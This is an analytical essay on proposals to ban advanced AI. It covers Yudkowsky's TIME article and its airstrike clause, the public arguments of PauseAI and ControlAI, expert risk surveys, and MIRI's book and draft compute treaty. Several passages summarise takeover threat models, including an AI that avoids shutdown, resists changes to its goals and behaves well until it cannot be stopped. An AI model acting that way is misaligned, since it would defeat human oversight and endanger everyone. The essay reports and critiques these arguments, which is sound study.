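Yudkowsky doesn't appeal to later generations or to humanity's long-run potential in the article or in the two addenda he wrote over the next two days. He doesn't mention descendants or the settlement of space. He comes closest when he writes of Earth dying or surviving, but both times the surrounding sentences are about whether the people on it live. The longest future period he mentions is the thirty years or so that safety research might need.

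### The terms of the ban

Yudkowsky wants governments to do the following:

- Shut down all large training runs and all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train the most powerful AI. There are to be no exceptions, even for governments and militaries.
- Put a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years as training methods become more efficient.
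- Track all sales of GPUs.
- Make immediate multinational agreements, so that the forbidden work can't move elsewhere.
- If a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
- State openly in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

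Yudkowsky gives no figure for the ceiling on computing power used in training. If he could write any law he liked, he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology. The exemption would not cover AI that is trained on text from the internet or that reaches the point of talking or planning. He would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

The last item caused the most trouble, because some readers took it as a proposal to use nuclear weapons. In an addendum of 31 March, Yudkowsky explained that he meant the risk of retaliation. He argued that if a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement builds a data centre that might kill everyone, the allies should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if that country threatens a nuclear response. He still supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to announce their position well in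 advance, since he thinks both world wars started because it was unclear what would make other countries fight.

The original wording supports him, since running some risk of a nuclear exchange doesn't mean starting one. But the phrase is vague and appears in the same sentence as the claim that a full nuclear exchange would be the lesser evil, so it was easy to misread. He also admitted in the addendum that he didn't expect any of this to happen, writing, "I expect that we all die."

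### Whether the terms need the distant future

One can check whether the article's demand to accept a risk of nuclear war can be justified without counting future generations. It looks like a demand that only a longtermist would make. If the survivors of a war could rebuild and have trillions of descendants, while extinction by AI would leave nobody, then almost any war would be worth risking to prevent extinction.

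The following figures are illustrative, don't come from Yudkowsky, and cover only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. If the treaty lowers the chance of extinction by 50 percentage points but adds a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, it saves 4 billion lives on average (half of 8 billion) and loses 250 million (5% of 5 billion), so it is easily worth it. If it lowers the chance of extinction by only one point and adds the same risk of war, it saves 80 million lives on average and still loses 250 million, so it is a bad idea.

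| Fall in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost to war | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 4 billion | 250 million | +3.75 billion |
| 10 points | 800 million | 250 million | +550 million |
| about 3 points | 250 million | 250 million | about zero |
| 1 point | 80 million | 250 million | −170 million |

The sums are crude because they slightly overstate the extra deaths the war would cause, since AI would otherwise have killed some of its victims, and ignore any lives the forbidden AI might have saved. But they show that Yudkowsky's argument depends on a high probability of extinction, not on people in the distant future. If that probability is above 95%, he can justify the treaty by counting only people alive today, including children.

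A longtermist could support the treaty even while thinking that AI will almost certainly be harmless. On Bostrom's conservative figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, even the one-point reduction is worth 100 trillion lives on average, far more than the 250 million, provided that the war leaves enough people to rebuild. Yudkowsky does not argue this way. He insists that he does not mean "maybe possibly some remote chance", which he would have little reason to stress if a remote chance were enough for him. In the addendum, he defends the nuclear clause by appealing to the self-interest of countries that have come to fear for "their own populations and all of humanity".

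A social media post that Yudkowsky later deleted is awkward evidence on the other side. Three days after the TIME article, somebody asked him how many people may die to prevent superhuman AI. He answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable reproductive population, with room to spare and a sustainable food supply. As long as that held, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." Torres drew attention to the exchange in Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* (2023).

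That reason is purely about the distant future. Torres notes that a viable population might be as small as 150, though more conservative estimates put it at 40,000. If only living people count, a war that spares even 40,000 out of 8 billion is hardly better than extinction. Yudkowsky evidently thought it was much better, and the reason he gave was that humanity could still reach the stars. So he does care about humanity's long-run future, regardless of the reasons he gave in TIME.

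Torres goes further and claims that Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion people die "for the sake of" reaching the stars. This leaves out Yudkowsky's main premise, that the same people will die anyway if nobody stops the AI. It also treats two different demands as one. The post was about the largest number of deaths he would accept in the worst case, and its argument depends on the distant future, whereas the article asks governments to accept some risk of war for reasons that don't.

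### Readers who put the risk lower

If the case for the treaty depends on a high probability of doom, then people who reject that probability should reject the treaty, and many did. Readers argued about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, beneath *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a post with long quotations from the article. A reader called justsaying agreed that a 99% chance of doom would justify massively increasing the risk of nuclear war. But justsaying put the chance below 20%, believed that most AI experts did the same, and called the plan "absolutely insane" on that assumption. Another reader, titotal, thought it highly unlikely that increasing the risk of nuclear war could make sense at 10%.

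Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that even a 15% risk of extinction would be reason to fear AI far more than nuclear war. Someone else told titotal to do the arithmetic before dismissing the proposals if the risk is 10 or 20%, and pointed out that governments accept small increases in nuclear risk for lesser goals, perhaps including aid to Ukraine.

Bensinger is right on the illustrative figures, because a treaty that removed 10 of those 15 points would save 800 million lives in expectation and lose 250 million. But justsaying asked him how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, and how much of the risk from AI the strategy would remove. The conclusion depends on both answers. If the chance of war is 30%, the expected deaths rise to 1.5 billion, and the treaty must lower the risk of extinction by about 19 points to offset them,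 which is impossible if that risk starts at 15%.

A chance of war as low as 5% therefore seems plausible only if the great powers already agree about the danger. Yudkowsky assumes that they would. His example in the addendum is an alliance of Britain, the United States and China facing Russia, and in the 2026 essay it is the United States and China facing North Korea. His plan makes some sense under that assumption, because a lone country would have little to gain by defying everyone else. If China did not share the fear, bombing its data centres would carry a much higher risk of war. China would probably reject an ultimatum, as the American government would if it received a similar one about OpenAI.

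titotal also objected that the article accepts a risk of nuclear war to prevent mere training runs. It is true that most large runs would probably not produce a superintelligence, so destroying one data centre might remove only a sliver of the danger. Yudkowsky's answer in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is that the strike protects the whole arrangement. If the allies back down whenever a country has nuclear weapons, every nuclear power is free to ignore the ban. This is a fair reply if the ban is otherwise holding, and a poor one if it is already full of holes.

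David Mathers argued that someone whose estimate of the probability is far above that of other experts should hesitate to take extreme action on it, even after making some allowance for the disagreement. Otherwise, Mathers said, the most alarmed person in any field ends up deciding for everybody. Mathers found it much less worrying to recommend such action to governments, because they will also hear from more typical experts.

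A reader who worked in AI complained that Yudkowsky had misrepresented the field, whose members expect their work to do great good. Another reader, Linch, replied that surveys of AI researchers often give single-digit percentages for the chance of extinction or something similarly bad. At a risk of 5%, the illustration would justify a perfect treaty, which would save 400 million lives, but not one that only halved the risk and saved 200 million.

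Others dismissed the prediction altogether. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compared Yudkowsky to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968 and warned that the end would come within fifteen years. Ehrlich's example is a good reason to distrust confident prophecies of doom, but it isn't evidence about AI in particular. A sceptic who wants to reject the treaty on these figures has to bring 95% down to about 3%, and one bad precedent isn't enough to justify that.

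### Whether enforcing a treaty is violence

Much of the public quarrel was about something else, namely whether Yudkowsky had called for violence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge against AI's critics in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay for his firm, a16z, where he wrote that their position was "already calling for physical violence". (Andreessen also described the development of AI as an obligation "to our children, and to our future", so the appeal to children is not confined to one side.)

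Yudkowsky had answered this kind of criticism in his addendum of 30 March. He wrote that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and may get shot if they try to escape. An effective treaty, he argued, may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He had spelled out the airstrikes because he thought it dishonest to propose a policy and hide the harm it could do, and critics were free to argue that the harm was too great. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, while admitting that lawful force can be wrong. People don't ordinarily describe supporters of the police or the tax system as "calling for violence".

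This seems right as a defence of treaties in general, but his plan includes strikes on countries that never signed. Mathers objected in the Forum thread that attacking a non-signatory does not enforce a treaty. One reader replied that a country that openly built biological weapons could also expect trouble, whether or not it had signed the convention against them, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come before any bombs. Another cited Israel's airstrikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which led to war. Somebody pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power was attacking a country without nuclear weapons.

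Yudkowsky also cited Israel's 1981 strike on the unfinished reactor at Osirak. A commenter on another Forum copy of the article thought Israel was right to attack, but denied that the strike was a precedent, because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it. The commenter knew of no treaty that permits force against a country outside it unless that country attacks first. Yudkowsky conceded on 31 March that most agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal was "extraordinary". So "lawful force" describes only part of what he wants, because a strike on a country outside the agreement would be closer to an act of war, and supporters of the strike would have to justify it as self-defence.

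The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, traced some of the hostility to a difference between philosophical and political discussion. Philosophers can say that one outcome is worse than another without recommending anything. In politics, people who hear that extinction is worse than war will take it as support for starting a war to prevent extinction. Ngo wrote that someone might accept the comparison and still refuse to act on it, because they have a rule against starting wars, worry that endorsing one war makes others more likely, or think it wrong to act alone when many people dispute the danger.

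These reasons also count against judging a strike by expected deaths alone, since they could rule one out even where it would lower the expected number of deaths. They work less well as a defence of Yudkowsky, because he was telling governments what to do as well as ranking outcomes.

The dispute revived in April 2026, after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the criminal complaint alleges that a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the house, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. Altman responded by posting a photograph of his husband and child, hoping to deter anyone else, according to a Los Angeles Times article excerpted in Currier (2026). In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate with Liron Shapira, the engineer John Alioto argued that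 the TIME article's language was violent rhetoric that had helped create the situation.

Yudkowsky condemned the attack and wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in response. He now based the distinction on what people can foresee. In a well-run state, people know the rules and know that they won't get shot if they pay their taxes, whereas the victim of a firebomb has no such assurance. He wanted the ban to be similarly predictable, so that North Korea, for example, would know beforehand that the allies would destroy an unmonitored data centre "out of terror for our lives and the lives of our children". An announced strike on a non-signatory is easier to defend by this test than by the test of legality, since the country would at least have fair warning.

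He also argued that attacks on individuals could not work, even if the attacker had no scruples, because other people would replace any executive or researcher and the chips would go to another company. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the victims. He compared such attacks to killing puppies because one's child has cancer, which would achieve nothing however desperate the parent was.

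A reader of the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that it has to come from a state. The reader argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because it upheld rules the king was breaking, and that governments can be capricious too. This is a reasonable objection to equating "lawful" with "by the state". It doesn't weaken the practical argument for state enforcement, because no private group could enforce a ban on training runs in every country at once.

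## What PauseAI and ControlAI tell the public

Only governments can enforce a ban, so PauseAI and ControlAI try to build political support for one, largely by persuading voters to write to their representatives. Both groups write for people who may never have read about AI risk, so their websites show which reasons campaigners offer to the general public.

### What the two groups ask for

PauseAI is a network of volunteers and local chapters coordinated by a nonprofit, which also organises protests. According to its *FAQ*, PauseAI wants to ban more powerful general AI systems until people know how to make them provably safe and have them under democratic control. Nearly all existing AI would remain legal.

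In an October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty signed by every UN member, and for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. Under the proposal, nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. A model would count as more powerful if it had over 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), took over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

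This limit is far more precise than the one in the 2023 letter, but just as dated. The index of PauseAI's website now describes the proposal as a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general systems, without mentioning GPT-4. Despite the group's name, the proposal is a ban with conditions for lifting it, and it may not be temporary. In the 2024 text, PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever work out how to make such systems safe, and says that in that case governments should never allow their training.

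ControlAI, a nonprofit founded and led by Andrea Miotti, has a narrower target. In *Superintelligent AI*, it asks governments to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence, and lists more than 125 British lawmakers as supporters. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 article for the radio station LBC, Miotti wanted other AI development to continue because defence, science and the economy need it. He rejected a global regulator, preferring a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else from building it. Alex Sobel, a British MP, had just introduced a bill along these lines.

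### The reasons PauseAI gives

The 2024 proposal gives few reasons for a pause and does not mention deaths or extinction. PauseAI writes that a superintelligence would be too powerful for a single company or country to control (loss of control, kind 5), and that banning training on copyrighted material would help with copyright problems and slow the growth of inequality (present harms, kind 6).

PauseAI makes its case about extinction on a separate page, *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*. It begins by claiming that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its developers intend. According to the page, an AI will have reason to gather resources, avoid being switched off and stop people from changing its goals, whatever those goals are. People would then be in its way, much as animals are in the way of people who want their habitat. An AI that understood this might behave well until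 it was certain that nobody could stop it.

PauseAI adds that a single rogue AI would be enough, even if almost all the others behaved. This is the weakest step because it assumes, without arguing for it, that people could not contain the rogue AI with help from the well-behaved systems.

For most of the page, PauseAI warns of extinction without explaining what would be lost (kind 4). It mentions deaths mainly in quotations, including Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die and Jaan Tallinn's remark that "lives are being risked". PauseAI also argues that a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give its operator unimaginable power, which might lead to a utopia or to "an Orwellian nightmare". This argument supports PauseAI's condition about democratic control, which the fear of extinction alone would not justify, because a safe superintelligence under one company's command need not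 kill anybody.

PauseAI's newer campaign, *AI is not just coming for your job*, begins with the lawyers, teachers, drivers and others whose work AI companies hope to automate. It then lists decisions that people are handing to AI, such as who gets a loan, who gets bail and "what your children are taught". It mentions extinction only after these, as something leading scientists have warned about. PauseAI asks for a pause until developers can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, so that people "stay in charge of their future".

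Like the present harms in the 2023 letter, job losses and unaccountable decisions are weak reasons to halt training. For example, an AI that passed every safety test could still put a translator out of work.

### A plane with a 14% chance of crashing

In both its FAQ and its page on extinction, PauseAI asks readers whether they would accept an invitation to a test flight on a new plane whose engineers think it has a 14% chance of crashing. In the FAQ, PauseAI adds that "we're all boarding the AI plane".

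This comparison appeals to readers' concern for their own lives. Someone with no children, no interest in later generations and little concern for the other passengers would still refuse to board. It is therefore a living-people reason (kind 1), and its moral premise, that the reader would rather not die, is very modest. The line about everyone boarding also suggests a complaint about consent (kind 7), since passengers normally choose to fly.

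The comparison works best if people lose nothing by staying on the ground. A healthy person loses little by declining a test flight, but someone with a fatal illness might accept a 14% risk if the plane were going to the only hospital that could treat them. People who hope AI will cure diseases see the choice roughly this way. PauseAI could reply that most of the passengers are not dying, and that the dying shouldn't decide for everybody else. It is also asking to wait for a safer plane, which a sick passenger might accept if the wait were short.

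Another difference is that aircraft engineers can draw on tests and a long record of crashes, whereas AI researchers are guessing about a machine that nobody has built. This makes the 14% less reliable but not necessarily too high, so the uncertainty is little reason for reassurance.

### Where the 14% comes from

The number almost certainly comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which the research group AI Impacts ran between June and August 2022. It surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave the worst outcome 14% on average, and the median answer was 5%, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* PauseAI's FAQ has the same two figures.

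"Extremely bad" is broader than extinction, so the 14% is not quite the chance of a crash that kills everyone on board. Grace (2023), who worked on the survey, acknowledged this and said her team had added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording also covers futures in which people survive but lose power.

A larger survey in 2023 reached 2,778 AI researchers and gave similar results:

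- Asked for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 1,321 of them gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports.
- *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for the next hundred years.
- In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the figure is that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

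PauseAI's number is still accurate, but it is a mean, and a minority of very worried researchers raise it. At least half of those who answered the extinction question put the risk at 5% or less, which is still a far higher risk than people would accept when boarding a plane.

PauseAI's FAQ also gives a higher average, 30% among AI safety researchers, but warns that people who expect disaster are more likely to enter that field, and that the opposite bias may affect AI researchers in general. Such selection can be very strong. The audience at a public Harvard event on AI and existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began.

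In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey as a benchmark, comparing it with the answers of 241 language models, whose median was 10%. This adds little to the researchers' estimates, because the models learned from what people had already written about the danger.

### How ControlAI explains extinction

ControlAI has been unusually clear about what it means by "extinction". *Extinction from AI*, its earlier guide for the public, insists that experts really do mean that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, could die". That statement moves the warning from kind 4 to kind 1. *RA x ControlAI video*, the script of a video ControlAI made with the animation channel Rational Animations, similarly refers to AIs that could "kill everyone on earth".

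ControlAI's other pages are less explicit. *What is AI Extinction Risk?* warns that superintelligent AI could "overpower and wipe out humanity", which still describes killing. The group's home page warns only of the extinction of the human race. The petition in *Sign our open statement* has over 200,000 supporters and asks governments to "secure our future", but it does not specify whether that means the next ten years or the next million.

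ControlAI's other main reason is loss of control, and an earlier version of its home page was titled *Fighting to keep humanity in control*. ControlAI argues that developers grow AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and so cannot set their goals precisely. It also argues that a country that won the race to superintelligence would only have handed control to the AI. This is a good reason not to race for a government that agrees nobody can control such a system, but it won't persuade one that expects its own developers to solve the problem first.

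Miotti's LBC article adapts the argument for readers who care about national security. He writes that superintelligence could overpower governments, undermine the sovereignty of every nation and threaten "every citizen". He also quotes an engineer who had just resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people developing superintelligence think it "could kill us all" by 2030.

Miotti goes too far when he claims that slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. If superintelligence is going to kill everyone, a ten-year delay gives about eight billion people another ten years of life and gives researchers ten more years to find a way to prevent it. That counts as nothing only if all that matters is whether humanity eventually dies out. He probably means that a slower race still ends in extinction, which is a fair objection to a slowdown that nobody uses to make AI safe.

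Both versions of ControlAI's position also raise the question of force. The earlier guide mentions experts who recommend cyberattacks or preventive strikes on rival data centres, and presents early restrictions as a way to avoid reaching that point. But Miotti wants "credible deterrence" behind the ban and doesn't say what the deterrent would be, whereas Yudkowsky specified airstrikes.

### Barten and Meindertsma's article

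In their 2023 article calling for an AI Pause, Barten and Meindertsma argue that an AI as capable as a person could do AI research, improve itself repeatedly and become a superintelligence. They say it might then destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, just as people drive animals extinct while producing food.

In the article, Barten and Meindertsma mainly cite extinction, usually without explanation (kind 4). They refer to living people most plainly when they say that carrying on means "literally betting our lives" on companies solving an open scientific problem. They also complain about power (kind 5), pointing out that a textile worker in Bangladesh may want something quite different from what Sam Altman wants, and that a superintelligence might impose the wishes of a few chief executives on the whole world.

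They cite Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which argues at length for protecting humanity's long-run potential, but they take from it only a ranking of risks. They present these as risks of extinction, with AI above climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war combined. Barten runs an organisation devoted to existential risk, so he must have known the argument about future generations. They chose to leave it out, which could mean either that they found it unpersuasive or that they thought the case was strong enough without it.

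Like Yudkowsky, they compare a conflict with superintelligence to a game of chess, in their case against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. A reader of a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the cleverer side doesn't always win from a worse position, and claimed to be able to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, if it played without its queen. Another reader answered that an AI would start with two big advantages, the world's information and much greater speed. The objection still matters because people might be able to keep an early AI in a weak position, a possibility that comparing intelligence alone leaves out.

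### Children and later generations

The table leaves aside the questions and answers at the end of ControlAI's guides.

| Text | Deaths of living people | Children | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's 2024 proposal | No | No | No |
| PauseAI's FAQ | Yes, the plane | No | No |
| PauseAI's page on extinction | Yes, the plane and two quotations | No | No |
| PauseAI's jobs campaign | No, only "human extinction" | Yes, what they are taught | No |
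| ControlAI's earlier guide | Yes, "everyone" | No | Only about timing |
| ControlAI's current guide | Yes, "wipe out humanity" | No | Only about timing |
| Miotti's LBC article | Yes, "kill us all" | No | No |
| Barten and Meindertsma | Yes, "betting our lives" | No | No |

ControlAI writes in both of its guides that before ChatGPT most experts saw superintelligence as a distant problem for "future generations", and that this has changed. The group is telling its readers that they now face the danger themselves, so it would be a mistake to count the phrase, if found in a word search, as an appeal on behalf of people not yet born.

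PauseAI writes in its FAQ that Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Tegmark were "simply concerned about the future of humanity" when they first gave warnings. This is the closest these PauseAI pages come to a reason based on the distant future, but PauseAI uses it to show that AI companies didn't invent the fear of extinction, not as a reason to pause.

These texts also rarely mention children. The jobs campaign invites parents to share their stories and hopes to work with parent associations, but the harm to children it names is that a machine would decide what they learn. Yudkowsky wrote about a child who may not grow up, but none of these texts do.

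### What supporters write for effective altruists

Some PauseAI supporters also write for effective altruists, many of whom are used to arguments about the far future. In May 2024, one supporter posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum to recruit people for protests in eight cities. The essay would have suited almost any audience. Its author guessed that they were more likely to die from GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, than from an asteroid, a supervolcano, a plane crash or a brain tumour.

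In the comments, somebody asked about an economic model of an AI pause. A commenter who favoured the protests replied that reducing existential risk would probably matter more than almost any gains over the next thousand years, because humanity could have "zillions" of years to enjoy the benefits. The commenter attributed this distant-future reason (kind 3) to vaguely utilitarian preferences.

The same commenter, who was thinking about zillions of years, would nevertheless have accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, because AI might cure ageing or reduce other existential risks. Another reader found this "wild", because one ten-thousandth of 8 billion people is 800,000 expected deaths among people already alive, without counting future people.

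On Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction from a new model means a trillion lives lost on average. But those lives also depend on avoiding pandemics and other catastrophes. If the model lowered these other risks by more than 1 in 10,000, a longtermist should want it released.

Another commenter thought 800,000 was far too low, since AI might also cause disasters that fall short of extinction. This commenter assumed that deaths from AI follow the same statistical pattern as deaths in wars, and arrived at 67.6 million. The commenter is right to count smaller disasters, but the calculation is wrong because the formula has a minimum of 25.3 million deaths, which implies that every new model is certain to kill at least that many people.

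Comments in the thread also suggest that supporters think about which reasons to use with which audience. One commenter noted that most people worry far more about jobs than about extinction, and asked whether the movement should insist on its main concern or welcome people with other complaints. Someone replying to critics suggested that organisers could honestly do both by admitting that they care mostly about existential risk while forming a coalition with artists who have lost work. Others feared that a mass movement would become careless with evidence, and cited environmentalists who opposed nuclear power. PauseAI's later jobs campaign resembles the coalition approach.

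The remark about zillions of years doesn't establish the movement's real reason for wanting a pause. The people in the thread chose to comment on a forum for effective altruists, several of them opposed a pause, and the essay's author pointed out that PauseAI requires no particular set of beliefs. People who hold a distant-future reason can also be sincere about the public one, since someone can be afraid of dying and also care about what happens in a million years.

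PauseAI's 2026 appeal for funds on the same forum is better evidence of how the organisation addresses this audience. In their summary and theory of change, the staff didn't argue from astronomical future value, though many readers would have accepted that argument. They wrote about companies and states willing to gamble with everyone's lives without the world's consent. They were franker about tactics than PauseAI is on its public pages. They described the pause as a means to an end, chosen partly because a movement needs one clear demand, and said they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if somebody found one.

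## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 book and draft treaty

In September 2025, two and a half years after the TIME article, Yudkowsky restated his case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). It became a New York Times bestseller, and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to show how governments could carry out the ban it calls for.

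### Why they want a worldwide ban

The argument starts, as in the TIME article, from developers' inability to set an AI's goals directly or find them by inspecting the finished system. Hard tasks take persistence, so training tends to produce systems that pursue goals persistently, though not necessarily the goals their developers intended. The book compares this with natural selection, which rewarded only reproduction yet produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. A superintelligence whose goals differed as much from the intended ones would use the Earth's resources for its own goals rather than to keep people alive, and people would lose a fight with it.

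The TIME article gave little reason to expect an AI to be indifferent to people, and the comparison with evolution helps supply one. It shows that training can miss its target, but not that it will miss badly enough to kill everyone. Evolution also produced parents who love their children, which is fairly close to what selection rewarded, and developers can test and correct their systems as they build them. The book answers that tests on weaker systems are a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave, and that nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it.

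Several critics have challenged this part of the case. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a review by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", and an essay in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for it to be safe. It also lists a critique by Will MacAskill, who is evidently not persuaded by the book despite being one of the best-known advocates of longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

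Yudkowsky still thinks a ban in one country wouldn't be enough. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, he and Soares conclude that the only real way forward is a long-lasting global ban on advanced AI development.

Even sympathetic readers have wanted a "probably" in the book's title. The authors' reply, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend holding a vial of poison. A miracle cure is possible, but nobody would mention it at that moment. This is a fair defence of the title, but it fits less well with the book's text, where the prediction also has no "probably" and the authors insist that they are not exaggerating for effect.

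### Loved ones, children and consent

The main reason the book gives for caring about superintelligence is that it would kill the reader and everyone the reader knows (kind 1, living people). The book calls building it an insane gamble with the lives of everyone on Earth, and suggests that governments could start by announcing that they would rather not die of it. The website warns that "our real loved ones" will very probably die unless the international community steps in.

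Children (kind 2) appear in the passage on enforcement, which describes a nuclear power that refuses to join the treaty and starts to build a forbidden data centre. In this scenario, the other powers should explain that they will destroy the data centre out of terror for their own lives and those of their children. Yudkowsky used nearly the same words in his 2026 essay on law. In TIME, he mentioned Nina's lost tooth to explain his own state of mind, whereas in this passage children are part of what one government should say to another.

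The complaint about consent (kind 7) is also plainer than it was in 2023. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody has asked families whether they agree to have their lives "put on the line for this mad science experiment".

### The lost future in the online supplement

The book's online supplement appeals to the distant future at some length, which the TIME article did not. There, *Losing the Future* raises the worry that joy itself will vanish from the part of the universe that Earth can reach, which might include a few billion galaxies. It describes the sky ten thousand years from now, with machines harvesting the energy of every star across ten thousand light years and nobody happy about it. It offers a guess of well under 50% for the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and a lower one for the chance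 that it would care about happy experiences. It describes the preferred outcome as galaxies "full of entities who care about one another, having fun".

This is clearly a distant-future reason (kind 3), and it fits the remark about reaching the stars that Yudkowsky posted and deleted in 2023. But the supplement is an odd place for a hidden main motive. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the book contains the entire core argument and the website adds nonessential background.

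They also explain that these passages are for people in AI who would not mind if machines replaced humanity. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. It also recounts a conversation in which Google's Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. People like this already think about the long-run future and expect AI to improve it, and Yudkowsky and Soares tell them it would not. They discuss the distant future to answer an argument for building superintelligence quickly, and expect that most readers won't need that answer because they simply don't want to be killed.

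On the same page they write that the deaths of people now alive and what happens afterwards both matter, and that the two concerns don't conflict because backing off is the best choice for both. They don't estimate how many people might live in the future or claim that those people outweigh the living. They say they care both about how the future of the universe goes and about "the children alive today". They would also see it as a betrayal if humans created machines that think and feel, only to enslave them, which is a reason of kind 8 (the moral status of AI).

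Torres claimed in 2023 that many notable signatories of the one-sentence statement on extinction would not consider it a tragedy if conscious digital beings replaced humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares both signed that statement. They hope humanity will one day build minds that surpass it, so Torres is right that they don't want *Homo sapiens* to stay as it is for ever. But they call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and compare killing everyone for the sake of a better future to a supervillain's behaviour.

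### What the treaty would ban

According to the introduction to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's technical governance team drafted the treaty because members of both houses of the US Congress had asked for concrete proposals. The team stresses that its members are not policy experts and that the draft's numbers are best guesses. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, also of the team, set out a very similar plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). A longer version of the paper, from November 2025, contains a full treaty text.

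The annotated draft sets the limits below. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and post-training is further training of a finished model.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training run from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Report first, with all the code; inspectors may monitor, pause or refuse it |
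| Training run below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No oversight |
| Linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few individuals. The book had suggested a limit of eight. The limits on chips and on training support each other. At full capacity, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and nearly two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone trying to break the training limit in secret would need a much larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

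The ceiling is a tenth of PauseAI's. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times the computation the ceiling allows. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that would have taken about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the start.

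For that reason they would also forbid research into more efficient ways of training general AI. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but without this restriction, dangerous training might eventually be possible on home computers, which they don't think anyone should monitor. People could keep using existing models, and safe, specialised work such as self-driving cars and medical technology would be exempt.

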